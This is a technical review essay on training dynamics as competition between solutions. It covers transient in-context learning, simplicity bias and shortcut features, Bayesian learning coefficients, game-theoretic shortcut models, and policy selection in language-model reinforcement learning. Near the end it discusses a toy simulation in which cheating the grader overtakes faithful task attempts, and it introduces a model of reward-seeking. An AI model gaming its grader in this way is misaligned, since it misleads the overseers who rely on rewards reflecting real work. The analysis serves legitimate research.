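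It also leaves out the beginning of training, because Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors matches the network reasonably well. It therefore cannot explain how either circuit forms. However, their urn task produced transience in a one-layer transformer, which cannot contain the two-layer circuits that Singh and colleagues studied. So cooperation through a shared second layer is one route to transience, but transience does not require it.

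### Does memorization always win in the end?

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation, in which training first favors a simple solution and later a more accurate but more complex one. They trained two-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 15 noisy examples. Networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works on any such rule, and then specialized in the rules they were trained on. Networks trained on 362 or more rules stayed close to ridge regression until training ended.

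Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of the trained networks by how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. As expected, memorizing networks became more complex as the number of tasks grew, and they became more complex than the ridge solution at around the point where transience began. Above 32 tasks, the measured complexity unexpectedly stopped rising. Their theory also implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, but with many tasks it wasn't, and they leave open why.

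Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the wait for memorization only becomes very long. Even with many tasks, they saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing. Gibson and colleagues propose a limit $K^*$ on the number of chains $K$, beyond which the network can no longer store and retrieve the individual chains. They found that below this limit, generalization lasted for a time roughly proportional to $(K^*-K)^{-2}$. Halving the distance to the limit would then make generalization last four times as long, and beyond the limit it would last forever.

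These explanations are hard to tell apart in a run of limited length, because a takeover that would happen after the run ends looks the same as one that would never happen. Widening the network doesn't separate them either, because it adds storage and, in Wurgaft and colleagues' fits, also reduces the penalty on complexity. The difference matters for a population model, because if the network lacks the capacity to build a memorizing circuit, a formula that assumes one is available will wrongly predict that it takes over.

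### Transience without rival circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It studies the same kind of regression task with kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and cannot build new circuits. These models learn simple features first. The simplest useful ones capture the average training task, the next ones approximate ridge regression, and more complex ones encode the details of individual training tasks. The generalizing solution is therefore roughly the memorizing solution without the fine detail. In networks with fixed random features, error on new tasks fell and then rose again after about 10 million training samples.

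This matters for how to interpret a fitted share. Suppose a model keeps its generalizing solution $G$ and gradually adds a fraction $q$ of the correction that turns it into the memorizing solution $M$. Its output is

$$G + q\,(M-G) = (1-q)\,G + q\,M .$$

The right-hand side describes $M$ displacing $G$, but nothing in the model has shrunk. Measurements of the output cannot distinguish displacement from addition, so even the excellent fits by Park, Wurgaft and their colleagues don't establish that one circuit suppressed another. Ablation could help, because if memorization is an addition, switching off the parts that encode the fine detail should immediately restore the generalizing behavior.

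Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers, each on 256 tasks. All of them first approached ridge regression, so the early part of the pattern also appears in deeper networks. The tasks differed between networks mainly in their kurtosis, a statistic that describes how often extreme values occur. Networks trained on ordinary random tasks went on to memorize them. When the kurtosis deviated from that of a bell curve by only 30% of the usual amount, the networks memorized later, and when it matched the bell curve's, they kept generalizing throughout training. Every network had the same number of tasks, so task diversity alone cannot predict when networks memorize.

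Their theory covers only linear regression and does not explain what happened in Singh and colleagues' networks, where specific first-layer heads changed their function and the ability to use new labels disappeared. Constrained recall displaced in-context learning there, whereas in regression the memorizing solution may largely build on the generalizing one.

### When a single share is enough

A model with one share can describe a takeover if the output stays between two known predictions and the parts that both strategies need have already formed. Singh and colleagues' network meets the second condition after its early phase, because the second layer then hardly changes. If $s$ is held constant, the interaction matrix reduces to $a$ and $d$, and every remaining entry is negative, so the strategies only compete. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes the corresponding stage in their networks.

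Predicting whether a strategy will form requires separate variables for the shared and private parts, as does predicting the effect of intervening on either part. For example, suppose someone weakens the private part of constrained recall to preserve in-context learning. A one-share model predicts that this helps at any time. The three-part model predicts that it helps only after the shared layer has formed, and that doing it earlier delays in-context learning. Singh and colleagues' experiment with reshuffled labels supports the three-part model. Constrained recall was not useful on that data, and the networks stalled during training.

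## Simplicity bias and shortcut features

In the regression experiments, transformers learned a simple solution first and sometimes replaced it with a more complex one. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" to mean either that training finds simple solutions early or that training tends to end with them. In population terms, the first is a head start over solutions that develop later, and the second is a fitness advantage.

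The solution a network learns first can differ from the one that eventually dominates. Suppose a simple solution has 99% of the influence when a more complex one starts to grow, and the complex one has a constant fitness advantage of 0.001 per step. The complex solution takes the lead after about 4,600 steps. If training stops at step 3,000, the simple solution still has 83% of the influence, and an observer could wrongly conclude that training favors it in the long run. In grokking, the memorizing circuit also forms first, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient and wins under weight decay.

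Shortcut features are easily learned cues that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. Longer training can correct a shortcut that only has a head start, but it will entrench one that has a fitness advantage. Arguments that training favors misaligned goals because they are simple are ambiguous in the same way, since simplicity could give a goal either a head start or a fitness advantage.

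### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets whose features they could rank by simplicity. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify which of two classes the example belonged to. A single cutoff on the first number separated the classes, while each of the other 49 required four cutoffs because the classes alternated across five bands.

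Shuffling a feature's values across examples breaks its link to the class, so a drop in accuracy shows that the trained network used that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither the network's accuracy nor its confidence. The result was the same for three types of network and for a wide network given 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was removed.

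Shah and colleagues found similar results with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the class correctly for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. However, they fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, which is more than the simple feature can explain, so they presumably memorized most of the exceptions. Training on the examples that the simple feature got wrong seems to have produced this memorization, though it could have strengthened the complex features instead.

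Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The weights on the simple feature grow large while those on a complex one barely change. The proof covers a number of training steps that does not grow with the size of the problem, so it shows what the network learns first but not which features it would rely on after very long training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites further evidence that networks learn simple functions first, including functions that vary slowly with the input.

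These claims are harder to test on natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias mainly on partly artificial datasets, because there is no general definition of a feature.

### A learned feature removes the error

Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is one explanation for why the complex features never catch up. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, little error remains on that example to train the others.

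The cross-entropy loss makes this easy to calculate. If $z$ is the network's score in favor of the right class, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and the push to raise the score further is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} .$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score has a magnitude of 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067 at a score of 5. The training signal for every feature that could raise the score is therefore about 75 times weaker at the higher score.

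Suppose the score is a sum of contributions from two features, $z = z_1 + z_2$. Each contribution is $z_i = s_i\theta_i$, where $s_i$ is the feature's fixed strength in the data and $\theta_i$ is an adjustable weight. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the weights settle where $z_i = s_i^2\,g/\lambda$. Here $g = 1/(1+e^z)$ is the magnitude of the logistic loss gradient with respect to $z$. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_1^2 = s_2^2 = 1$, each feature contributes 1.96. If we raise $s_1^2$ to 9, the first feature contributes 4.72 and the second only 0.52, although $s_2$ is unchanged.

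In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength when a two-class network stays in the lazy regime, where a feature's growth is not proportional to its size. Features can therefore compete to reduce the same error without following a replicator equation.

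A thought experiment from earlier research illustrates the consequences of simplicity bias. A network is trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. It can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it has no remaining error from which to learn chess.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for reliance on shortcut features, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. According to the theory behind it, the error remaining on each example then no longer depends on how strong the features are. The method was tested on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. During training, color agreed with the label in 90% of images from one source and 80% from another, but in the test images it agreed only 10% of the time.

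| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, with images in gray | 73.5% | 73.0% |

When Pezeshki and colleagues showed the networks color without digits, the one trained with the penalty still used the shortcut and answered by color, but with less confidence than the ordinary network. This supports the idea that features compete for error, because keeping some error in place allowed the second feature to develop alongside the first.

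Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test images, which limits what the experiment can show. A second limit is that a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so digit shape could predict at most 75% of them, while color predicted 85% on average. Color was therefore both simpler and more predictive in training, so simplicity alone may not explain why the ordinary network relied on it.

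Starvation can also be incomplete. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) distinguishes "core" features, which determine the label, from "spurious" features, which only correlate with it. In its experiments, core features developed more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Networks could still learn the core features fully, and they did not forget the spurious ones afterward. When a shortcut fails on some examples, the remaining errors can train a core feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the imperfect simple feature, similar errors did not train the better feature, so leftover error alone does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

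### Shared pathways learn faster

A solution can also be learned early because more tasks contribute to training it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied this in networks that are linear except for hand-set gates, which switch pathways on or off for each input.

In their main example, inputs arrive in one of $M$ formats and outputs must leave in one of $M$ formats, which makes $M^2$ tasks. A network can use a separate hidden pathway for each task or send several tasks through the same one. Let $P$ be the number of tasks that share a hidden pathway, $B_1$ the strength of the input and output layers, and $B_2$ the strength of the hidden layer. Then

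$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\,E, \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,E,$$

where $E$ is the remaining error and $\tau$ sets the speed of training. Both layers learn faster when $P$ is larger, because every task that uses a weight adds to its gradient.

The signal passes through three layers, so the strength of the whole pathway is $a = B_1^2B_2$, a product of three factors. If the layers start in balance, with $B_2^2 = \sqrt P\,B_1^2$, training preserves that balance, and the two equations combine into

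$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{3P^{2/3}}{M^2}\,a^{4/3}E .$$

This is the three-factor growth law derived earlier, with an extra term for sharing. With ten formats on each side, a pathway shared by all 100 tasks grows about 21.5 times as fast as a dedicated pathway of the same strength. If the error is constant and the same for both, the dedicated pathway would have to start 10,000 times as strong as the shared one to win.

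All these arrangements can reach zero training error, so they can't be distinguished by their final loss. The shared one comes to dominate because it reduces the error first. It also generalizes better, since it works on combinations of formats that were absent from training. In simulations with ten formats, shared pathways dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with rotated and rearranged versions of standard image datasets. The effect depended on small initial weights. With large ones, the networks stayed in the lazy regime, fitted the training tasks equally well and failed on new combinations.

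*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the race to networks with ordinary ReLU neurons, which in effect set their own gates. In its example, the fastest arrangement combined a pathway shared by all contexts with pathways that each served two contexts. The ReLU network learned this arrangement. In simulations of the race, pathways that served only one context stayed inactive.

When circuits compete during training, how easily a network learns a feature depends on the whole set of tasks as well as on the feature itself. A complex feature that helps with many tasks could outgrow a simple shortcut that helps with only one.

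### What a Bayesian learner prefers in the end

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives a precise account of which solution wins in the end. It applies to models in which many different weights produce the same function, as in neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities on $n$ training examples. For the region of weights around a given solution, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the region's contribution to the total probability of the data. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

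$$F = nL + \lambda\ln n ,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss per example. From here on, $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient and not the strength of weight decay. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the learning coefficient $\lambda$ by volume. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so a solution with a large $\lambda$ needs its weights set more precisely. After $n$ examples, the data rule out weights whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum. This leaves a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \ln n$. In conventional models, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. *Estimating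 the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that the free energy formula also covers models for which that criterion is invalid.

If a simple solution has a loss 0.02 higher and a $\lambda$ 50 lower than a complex solution, the log odds in favor of the complex solution are $0.02n - 50\ln n$.

| Training examples | Gain from lower loss | Penalty for complexity | Log-odds of the complex solution |
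|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 345 | −325 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 461 | −261 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 506 | −6 |
| 26,000 | 520 | 508 | +12 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 515 | +85 |

The preference switches abruptly at about 25,350 examples. The odds go from 100 to 1 against the complex solution to 100 to 1 in its favor within about 500 examples.

Bayesian updating has replicator form, so we can also read this as a competition in which the number of examples, $n$, serves as time. The complex solution's advantage per example is $0.02 - 50/n$, which is positive once $n$ exceeds 2,500. From then on it gains on the simple solution, but it needs nearly 23,000 more examples to overtake it.

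If two solutions have the same loss, only the complexity term distinguishes them. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms the Bayesian learner favors. A difference of 1 in $\lambda$ makes the odds in favor of the solution with the lower $\lambda$ grow in proportion to the number of examples.

### From the Bayesian result to gradient descent

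The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights at once. Gradient descent starts at one point and moves locally, and extra training steps do not add examples. With 10,000 examples, the Bayesian learner in the table gives the simple solution a much higher probability. Gradient descent would still move to the complex solution if the loss fell all the way along some path to it, because the gradient has no term that favors a larger volume of weights. With 30,000 examples, the Bayesian learner gives the complex solution the higher probability, but gradient descent may get stuck at the simple one. Noise in training can create some preference for larger volumes, but ordinary training noise doesn't generally reproduce the Bayesian probabilities.

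*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the coefficient provably determines the free energy, to leading order, in the Bayesian setting. For gradient descent, the connection is still a conjecture. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this conjecture in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the features as regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5.

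Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior with increasing amounts of data and observed the main predicted switch between polygons. Stochastic gradient descent also moved from solutions with high loss and low complexity to ones with low loss and high complexity, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose with each sudden drop in loss. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition in training, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The matching order of the transitions supports this, but the free energy formula can't predict how many training steps a network will take to switch.

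### Training examples as players in a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models shortcut learning as an evolutionary game in which the players are training examples. It assumes that the network contains two separate subnetworks, one for a core feature and one for a shortcut. An example's strategy is the subnetwork that its gradient mainly strengthens, and its payoff is how much its loss drops after an update.

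Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have received, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure interference between them. The payoffs are

| Strategy of the example | Update strengthens the core subnetwork | Update strengthens the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | $A$ | $-\gamma A$ |
| Shortcut | $\gamma B$ | $B$ |

with $A = 1+\gamma w_2-w_1$ and $B = 1-w_2-\gamma w_1$. These are the errors that remain on examples of each kind. Strengthening the shortcut harms examples that follow the core strategy, while strengthening the core helps examples that follow the shortcut. This asymmetry comes from the gradient directions that Li and colleagues assume.

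Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, so the shortcut is ahead. Then $A = 1.05$ and $B = 0.65$. There are two equilibria, one in which all examples follow the core strategy and one in which all follow the shortcut. In each, no single example could raise its payoff by switching. The core equilibrium is payoff-dominant because its payoff is higher, 1.05 against 0.65. But if half the examples follow each strategy, the average payoff is 0.26 for the core strategy and 0.49 for the shortcut. The shortcut is therefore risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice when it is uncertain which strategy the other examples follow. The core strategy has the higher payoff only if more than 62% of examples already follow it.

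Li and colleagues then impose a selection rule. At each step, the strategy with the higher payoff gains one example, and then each example switches strategy by mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$. They ask where the population spends nearly all its time in the long run as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Under their theorem for full-batch descent, which uses all the examples at every step, the answer is the shortcut equilibrium. In the worked example, about 62% of the examples must switch by mistake at the same time for the population to leave the shortcut equilibrium, compared with only 38% for the core equilibrium.

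With random small batches, the theorem implies that the core feature wins if $A$ exceeds $B$ and the dataset is large enough. A few core examples can land in the same batches by chance and receive nearly the full payoff of 1.05. With a batch size of 128, about 504 core examples are enough for this to be possible, regardless of the dataset's size. The full-batch rule would require about 30,900 core examples in a dataset of 50,000.

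### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern infinitely long training, and the batch theorem requires only that a favorable grouping has a nonzero probability. For 504 core examples among 50,000 to outperform the shortcut, they would have to fill most of the places in about five batches, which has a probability below one in $10^{1000}$. In typical groupings, each batch of 128 has nearly the same mix as the whole dataset, so the threshold stays close to 62%. The model therefore predicts that, in any realistic run with rare mistakes, the initial share determines which strategy wins under both training methods. Batches of a single example are an exception, because each example then interacts only with its own strategy.

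The full-batch theorem also depends on how far ahead the shortcut is. From the payoffs, the shortcut is risk-dominant only if

$$(1-\gamma^2)(w_2-w_1) < 2\gamma\,(1-w_1-w_2).$$

With $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0.6$, this condition fails, and even full-batch descent selects the core feature because so little error remains on the shortcut examples. Li and colleagues state the corresponding condition with $w_1$ and $w_2$ exchanged on the left-hand side, but their proof uses the order given here, which agrees with the algebra.

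They also call a continuous version of their model a replicator flow, but it lacks the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of core examples. A strategy whose share has fallen to zero can therefore reappear, and a rare one can spread quickly. In this version, data noise makes learning fade over time, which preserves the shortcut's early lead much as early stopping would. Optimizer noise pushes the average of $\alpha$ toward one half, which helps the core feature if the shortcut would otherwise dominate but would hurt it if it were already winning.

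The selection rule does not follow from gradient descent. If both subnetworks affect an example's output, the example's gradient contains a part for each, and the sizes of those parts change as the weights change, so the example does not switch between two fixed gradients. To derive the rule from the loss, one would have to show that these changes follow the payoffs.

### Evidence on subnetworks and batch size

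Li and colleagues tested their account on Colored-MNIST, where color matched the label in 90% of images. Color explained 25% of the variation between images, and the digit category explained 17%. Color dominated early in training and the digit later, which fits their argument that networks first learn the features that vary most.

The next experiment compared full-batch training with a batch size of 128. Both networks fitted all the training images, but the examples' gradients grouped by color in the full-batch network and by digit in the small-batch network. Accuracy on new images with the same color pattern was 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for small batches. A network that used only color would have scored 90%. If both networks got every image with the usual color right, the full-batch network got about 71% of the images with conflicting colors right, and the small-batch network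 about 81%. Small batches may have reduced the reliance on color, but the full-batch network did not rely on color alone, and with only one pair of accuracies, the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence for separate subnetworks is mixed. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network to recognize either digit category or color, with a penalty that favors using few neurons. Of 32 neurons, the retrained layer used three for digit and a different one for color. However, the penalty would produce small groups even if many neurons carried both kinds of information, and the test didn't examine earlier layers. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also found distinct subnetworks for core and spurious features. But in the neural race, pathways that serve several purposes learn faster, which is a reason to expect overlap.

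Other experiments don't show that small batches generally favor core features. Shah and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate, momentum and weight decay on the dataset with the imperfect simple feature, and the best networks they found still ignored the perfect complex features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent favors the shortcut in a simple logical task. Its simulations use batches of 5,000 examples.

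Batch noise can change which circuit wins without favoring a core feature. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) studies a simplified setting in which a network learns to reproduce its inputs. With any batch smaller than the full dataset, training converges to a solution built from a single data point.

The learning rate may matter more than the randomness of the batches. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that large learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across a variety of datasets and networks. The paper's explanation is that networks trained this way make confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails, and the resulting losses dominate the gradient. These examples can teach the core feature, so the effect is the opposite of gradient starvation.

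An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying the batch size, keeping the learning rate and the number of updates fixed, and testing on images with reversed colors. If batch noise reduces the reliance on color, adding similar noise to full-batch gradients should reduce it too.

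## Selection among policies in reinforcement learning

Competitors are easier to observe in reinforcement learning of a language model than in the experiments described so far, where researchers had to find them inside a network's weights. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training raises the probability of responses that score above average. The competitors can be policies, meaning whole ways of responding. A policy's share is the fraction of responses that follow it, which researchers can count, and its fitness is the average reward its responses receive. Researchers can measure fitness before training begins, so they don't have to infer it from the growth that the population model is meant to explain.

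The training process also resembles selection. A common policy gets more reinforcement than a rare one because the model samples it more often, and a policy it never samples gets none. If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses behaviors it already has, it is selection without mutation. Even then, the replicator equation is exact only for fixed policies under the natural gradient, and ordinary training differs from it in ways that affect which policy wins and when.

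### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which they knew all the competitors in advance. They wanted it to behave like the mixture

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is the policy's share. The shares do not depend on the prompt. If training on one kind of prompt changes them, behavior should therefore change on every other kind too.

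The main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labeled Distribution A or Distribution B. A policy called Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. Every response began with the policy's name. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote 1,500 example responses to 375 questions, four per question to cover each combination of policy and label, and fine-tuned the model on them until it chose each name about half the time.

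Reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers, then raised Alice's share to nearly 100%. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were identical under both labels, so the drop under label B was not due to lost knowledge. Training on label B instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero.

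If Alice's share doubles, accuracy under label A should roughly double too, but it rose by only about 60%. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their accuracy tests, which always took the model's most likely next word and so exaggerated small imbalances between the policies. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the mixture formula implies.

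The result held for three other models. Each figure is the average accuracy over five runs:

| Model | Trained label, before and after | Other label, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried less artificial versions. In one, they removed the labels and used two different kinds of test, science questions and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy there from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37% to zero. In another, the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, and accuracy under the untrained label fell from 40% to 15%.

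In a third version, the policies had no names and differed in the language of their reasoning. The English policy answered under label A and the Chinese policy under label B. After training on label B, the model reasoned in Chinese on 97% of label B prompts and 95% of label A prompts, up from about 40% on each. The reward never depended on the language, and Chinese spread because it occurred together with correct answers.

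### Twenty policies and a moving cutoff

A larger experiment had six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered under three of the labels and refused under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the policy that answered under exactly those three had a share of nearly 100%, and accuracy under B, C and E had fallen to zero.

This is a stronger test of the mixture formula than Alice and Bob. On a prompt with label A, ten of the twenty policies give the right answer, so the model could have earned full reward by using one policy for A, another for D and a third for F. It instead settled on the one policy that works for all three labels, which suggests that training changed a single set of shares common to all prompts.

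In another experiment, each question had a year label from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The three policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time. After further training on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered them.

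The first of these training stages also provides a small test of how ties are resolved. On 2025 questions, the policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 earn the same reward. The replicator equation preserves the ratio between tied policies, so if the ratio began at 3 to 1, as in the fine-tuning examples, the 2025 cutoff's share could never exceed 75%. It reached 81%, so the ratio must have grown to at least 4.3 to 1. Barzdukas and colleagues' theorem about tied policies predicts this growth for the ordinary gradient.

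These experiments show that a network can behave like a mixture of fixed policies during reinforcement learning, but not that ordinary language models do, because Barzdukas and colleagues set the policies and their starting shares by hand. The researchers also did not compare the speed of the takeovers with the speed the equation predicts. They describe their models as small and synthetic, and found it hard to combine the more natural variations in one experiment. Even the version with two reasoning languages took several attempts before fine-tuning produced a stable mixture.

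### Luck and late winners

Real training samples a limited number of responses, so chance affects which policies it reinforces. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small experiment with three equally correct answers and GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The model collapsed onto a single answer within 300 steps even when all three began with equal probability. An uneven start made the collapse faster and its result more predictable.

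An answer that happens to appear more often in the first few batches receives more reinforcement, so it appears more often in later ones. This resembles random drift in a biological population, except that the early lead reinforces itself. Rare answers can also effectively disappear. If the model writes 256 responses per step, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps. The replicator equation leaves out this sampling effect, so even the rarest type keeps growing smoothly.

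*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the alignment research group Geodesic, simulates a case with unequal rewards. A model can attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or cheat the grader, which always works. Cheating eventually wins under the exact gradient, but a low initial probability of cheating can delay this for a long time, for example if the model starts by cheating 1% of the time, making a faithful attempt 10% of the time and failing otherwise.

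| | Faithful attempts reach 50% | Cheating overtakes them |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 3 time units | 11.5 time units |
| Ordinary gradient | 8 time units | about 2,000 time units |

Under the ordinary gradient, the share of cheating falls to about 0.3%, then recovers very slowly because the model hardly ever samples it. Someone who stopped training after 500 units would conclude that the reward favors faithful work. When Geodesic used sampled responses, the outcome also varied between runs. Some starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient led to cheating when the model happened to sample it early.

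### Reweighting or new abilities

A mixture of fixed policies is a good model of reinforcement learning only if training mostly selects among existing abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it does, at least for the methods they examined. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@$k$, under which a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

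The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

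A reweighting model can produce this reversal. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k .$$

Suppose training raises $q$ from 30% to 60% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to 0.1% on another. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 30%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 56%, because the original model nearly always solves the second problem in that many tries and the trained model usually doesn't.

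A later replication is much weaker evidence than its wording suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive" after finding that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised success on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so with 64 attempts at each, the trained model solved 19 instead of 20.

Pass@$k$ can't fully separate selection from invention. A solution with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. If training made it common, it would look like a new ability even though the model could already produce it. The distinction also depends on whether the competitors are whole solutions or individual steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, so it succeeds on about one attempt in 1,000. If training raises the success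 rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. Training has only reweighted the steps, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

Yue and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction might extend what a language model can do past this limit. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

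*Select and Improve* (2026) separates selecting a strategy from improving at carrying it out. It finds that both contribute to the gains, and that improvement sometimes contributes less than selection. In its experiments, training could also lead a model to use different strategies for different problems. A mixture with the same shares for every prompt cannot represent this, although Barzdukas and colleagues' twenty-policy model seems to have behaved like such a mixture.

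If policies improve during training, their initial rewards may not predict which one will dominate. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models from scratch on several kinds of mathematical text, then applied reinforcement learning. The models usually converged on one format, most often the short programs of the TinyGSM dataset. But in one case the model converged on solutions in ordinary language, even though the TinyGSM format was more accurate at the start. The mixture model with fixed rewards would have predicted that the TinyGSM format would dominate, if both formats were common enough at the start that the difference in their frequencies did not matter.

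*Thinkless* (2025) shows how selection can interfere with improvement by reducing a policy's share before it has had enough practice. Its model chooses between long and short reasoning for each question. Short answers became less common at first because they were often wrong, then recovered as training made them more accurate. If training adjusted the choice too quickly, the model sent questions to long reasoning before it had learned to answer them briefly.

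A policy's fitness also depends on the mix of training tasks, so adding tasks can change which policy is fittest. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) varied the mix of visual tasks while keeping the model, reward, optimizer and training budget fixed. Depending on the mix, rewarding correct answers either reinforced a shortcut or taught the model to use the image.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

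The blog post *Physics of RL* combines selection, improvement and a variety of tasks in one model to study when training produces reward-seeking, loosely defined as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on it. A network can also earn high reward without this reasoning, by learning what works in each training environment (a task together with its grader). In the extreme case, it could memorize a table of good actions.

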